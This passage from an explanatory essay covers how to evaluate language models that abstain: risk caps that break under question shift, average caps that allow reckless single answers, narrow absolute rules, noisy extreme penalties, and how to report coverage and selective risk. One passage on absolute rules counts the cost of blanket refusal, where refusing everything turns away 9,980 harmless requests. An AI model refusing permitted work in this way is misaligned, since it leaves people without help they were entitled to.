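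All of these guarantees fail when the questions change. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In the 16 transfers where the model's overall error rate was above the cap, selective risk exceeded the cap in 14. A change in the mix of questions can be enough to break a guarantee. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that under a moderate shift between groups of questions, an ordinary threshold broke its cap in up to 47% of trials (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*). Separate thresholds for each group fixed this on one benchmark, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points.

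### A safe average can hide a reckless answer

A cap on selective risk limits the average risk across answers, so it can allow individual answers that a confidence threshold would forbid. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure of each of 99 answers and 60% sure of one more. It expects 99 × 0.001 + 0.4 = 0.499 errors in 100 answers, an average risk of 0.499%, so a cap of 0.5% lets it give all 100.

The matching per-answer threshold is 99.5%, which corresponds to a penalty of L = 199. The 99 safe answers then have a total expected score of +79.2, and the doubtful one has an expected score of −79.0, so releasing it cancels almost all of the expected gain from the others.

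Franc and colleagues proved that, in general, the best policy under a cap is still to answer whenever an answer's risk is below some threshold, but that threshold can be higher than the cap. In the example it is 40%, which is 80 times the cap. The threshold also depends on what other questions people ask. With 990 safe answers instead of 99, the same cap would allow ten answers at 60%, so a developer could fit more high-risk answers under the cap by adding easy questions.

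A cap on errors is reasonable when the total number is what matters, for example when a team of reviewers can correct five mistakes per thousand answers. When one error can kill the person who receives it, the evaluator also needs a threshold for each answer, because a cap on the average doesn't limit the risk in any single answer.

### When an absolute rule is defensible

An absolute rule works best when it forbids an act that the agent can recognize with certainty. For example, a pharmacy could forbid its software to recommend any dose above the maximum in an official table. A program can check each dose against the table before releasing the answer, and the software can refer the patient to a pharmacist instead of recommending a dose above the maximum. If the rule were "Never recommend a fatal dose", the software could be certain of obeying it only by recommending no dose at all, because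 even a dose within the table's limit may kill a patient whose kidneys are failing.

The agent also needs a safe alternative. A ban on giving patients schedules for reducing a drug would fail in the alprazolam case, because the patient might have a seizure without a schedule.

The forbidden category should also be narrow. In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, so refusing everything turned away 9,980 harmless ones. If a reliable test could pick out 40 requests that included all 20 harmful ones, an absolute ban on those 40 would turn away only 20 harmless requests. The list of bans has to be short because two absolute rules can conflict and leave the agent with no permitted option.

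Even then, the evaluator should count violations separately, because an infinite penalty would make the average score the same whether a system broke the rule once or every day.

### Why extreme penalties measure badly

A heavy penalty might be the right incentive and still be a poor way to measure performance. Suppose L = 999 and a system gives 1,000 answers with a true error rate of 0.1%. If it makes k errors, its average score is

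[(1,000 − k) − 999k]/1,000 = 1 − k

The system's expected score is 0. It makes no errors and scores +1 in 37% of runs, makes one error and scores 0 in another 37%, and makes at least two errors and scores below 0 in the remaining 26%. So the same system can look excellent, useless or dangerous depending on which questions the evaluator draws.

Comparing systems is no easier. A second system with half the error rate would score higher than the first in only about 47% of such tests, tie in 35%, and score lower in 18%. The evaluator would need about 100,000 answers from each system to reduce the standard error of its score to 0.1 points.

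An evaluator learns more by estimating the error rate and stating the uncertainty. If a system gives n answers without an error, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 error-free answers, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one answer is wrong, showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 answers. Abstentions don't count as answers, so a system that answers 20% of questions needs about 15,000 questions to produce 3,000 answers.

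A good system can easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without an error. A system would need a rate of about 0.01% to pass three times out of four.

The same arithmetic applies to any perfect record. Salem and colleagues saw no violations of their cap in 500 trials for two of their models, and they note that a true violation rate of up to about 0.6% would fit that result. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) warns that estimates of selective risk become unstable at very low coverage. For example, a system that answers 20 of 1,000 questions and gets them all right could still have a true error rate as high as 14%.

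### What to report

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with single scores by comparing two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions against 8%), and the second gives more correct ones (72% against 4.95%), so either can come out on top. A report should give both coverage and selective risk, with the number of answers behind them, and then the score at several penalties next to the always-abstain baseline:

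| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 | Score at L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 5% | 1% | +0.049 | +0.045 | 0 |
| Bold model | 80% | 10% | +0.64 | 0 | −7.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bold model scores higher when L is below about 8.4, and the cautious one scores higher above that. At L = 99, neither scores higher than a model that never answers. The table doesn't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the bold model might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5% of answers. If its confidence scores are available, the evaluator should compare the two models at the same coverage.

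If the prompt states a threshold, an evaluator should report coverage at several thresholds and whether individual decisions changed in the right direction. A small change in the right direction doesn't show that training with the stated penalty worked. When Terven and colleagues raised the stated threshold from 65% to 85%, coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points in the version trained with a matching penalty and by 2.2 points in a version trained with a fixed penalty.

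The evaluator also has to report what counted as an abstention and who decided. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a small language model as the judge, and it separately measures how often a system abstains when it should and how often its abstentions are appropriate. Unusable replies need their own rule. Terven and colleagues counted empty or cut-off replies from the trained models as errors, but the selector rejected such replies, which made them abstentions. At L = 99, each such reply would score 99 points lower as an error than as an abstention.

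The way an evaluator scores empty replies can reverse a result. In Gringras's study, GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the prompts written as if by doctors and for none of those written as if by patients, almost always because it had reached the length limit. When Gringras scored the empty replies as the worst kind of omission, the model appeared to withhold more from doctors than from patients. With the empty replies excluded, it withheld more from patients, as the other five models did.

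Errors need the same scrutiny as abstentions. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that automatic matching had marked wrong. They sampled separately from groups defined by the automatic grade and the filters' decisions, so 40 in 150 isn't an estimate of the overall rate of grading mistakes. The selector still had an advantage on TriviaQA after the corrections. But under a heavy penalty even one grading mistake matters, so evaluators should check every recorded error by hand before publishing the score.
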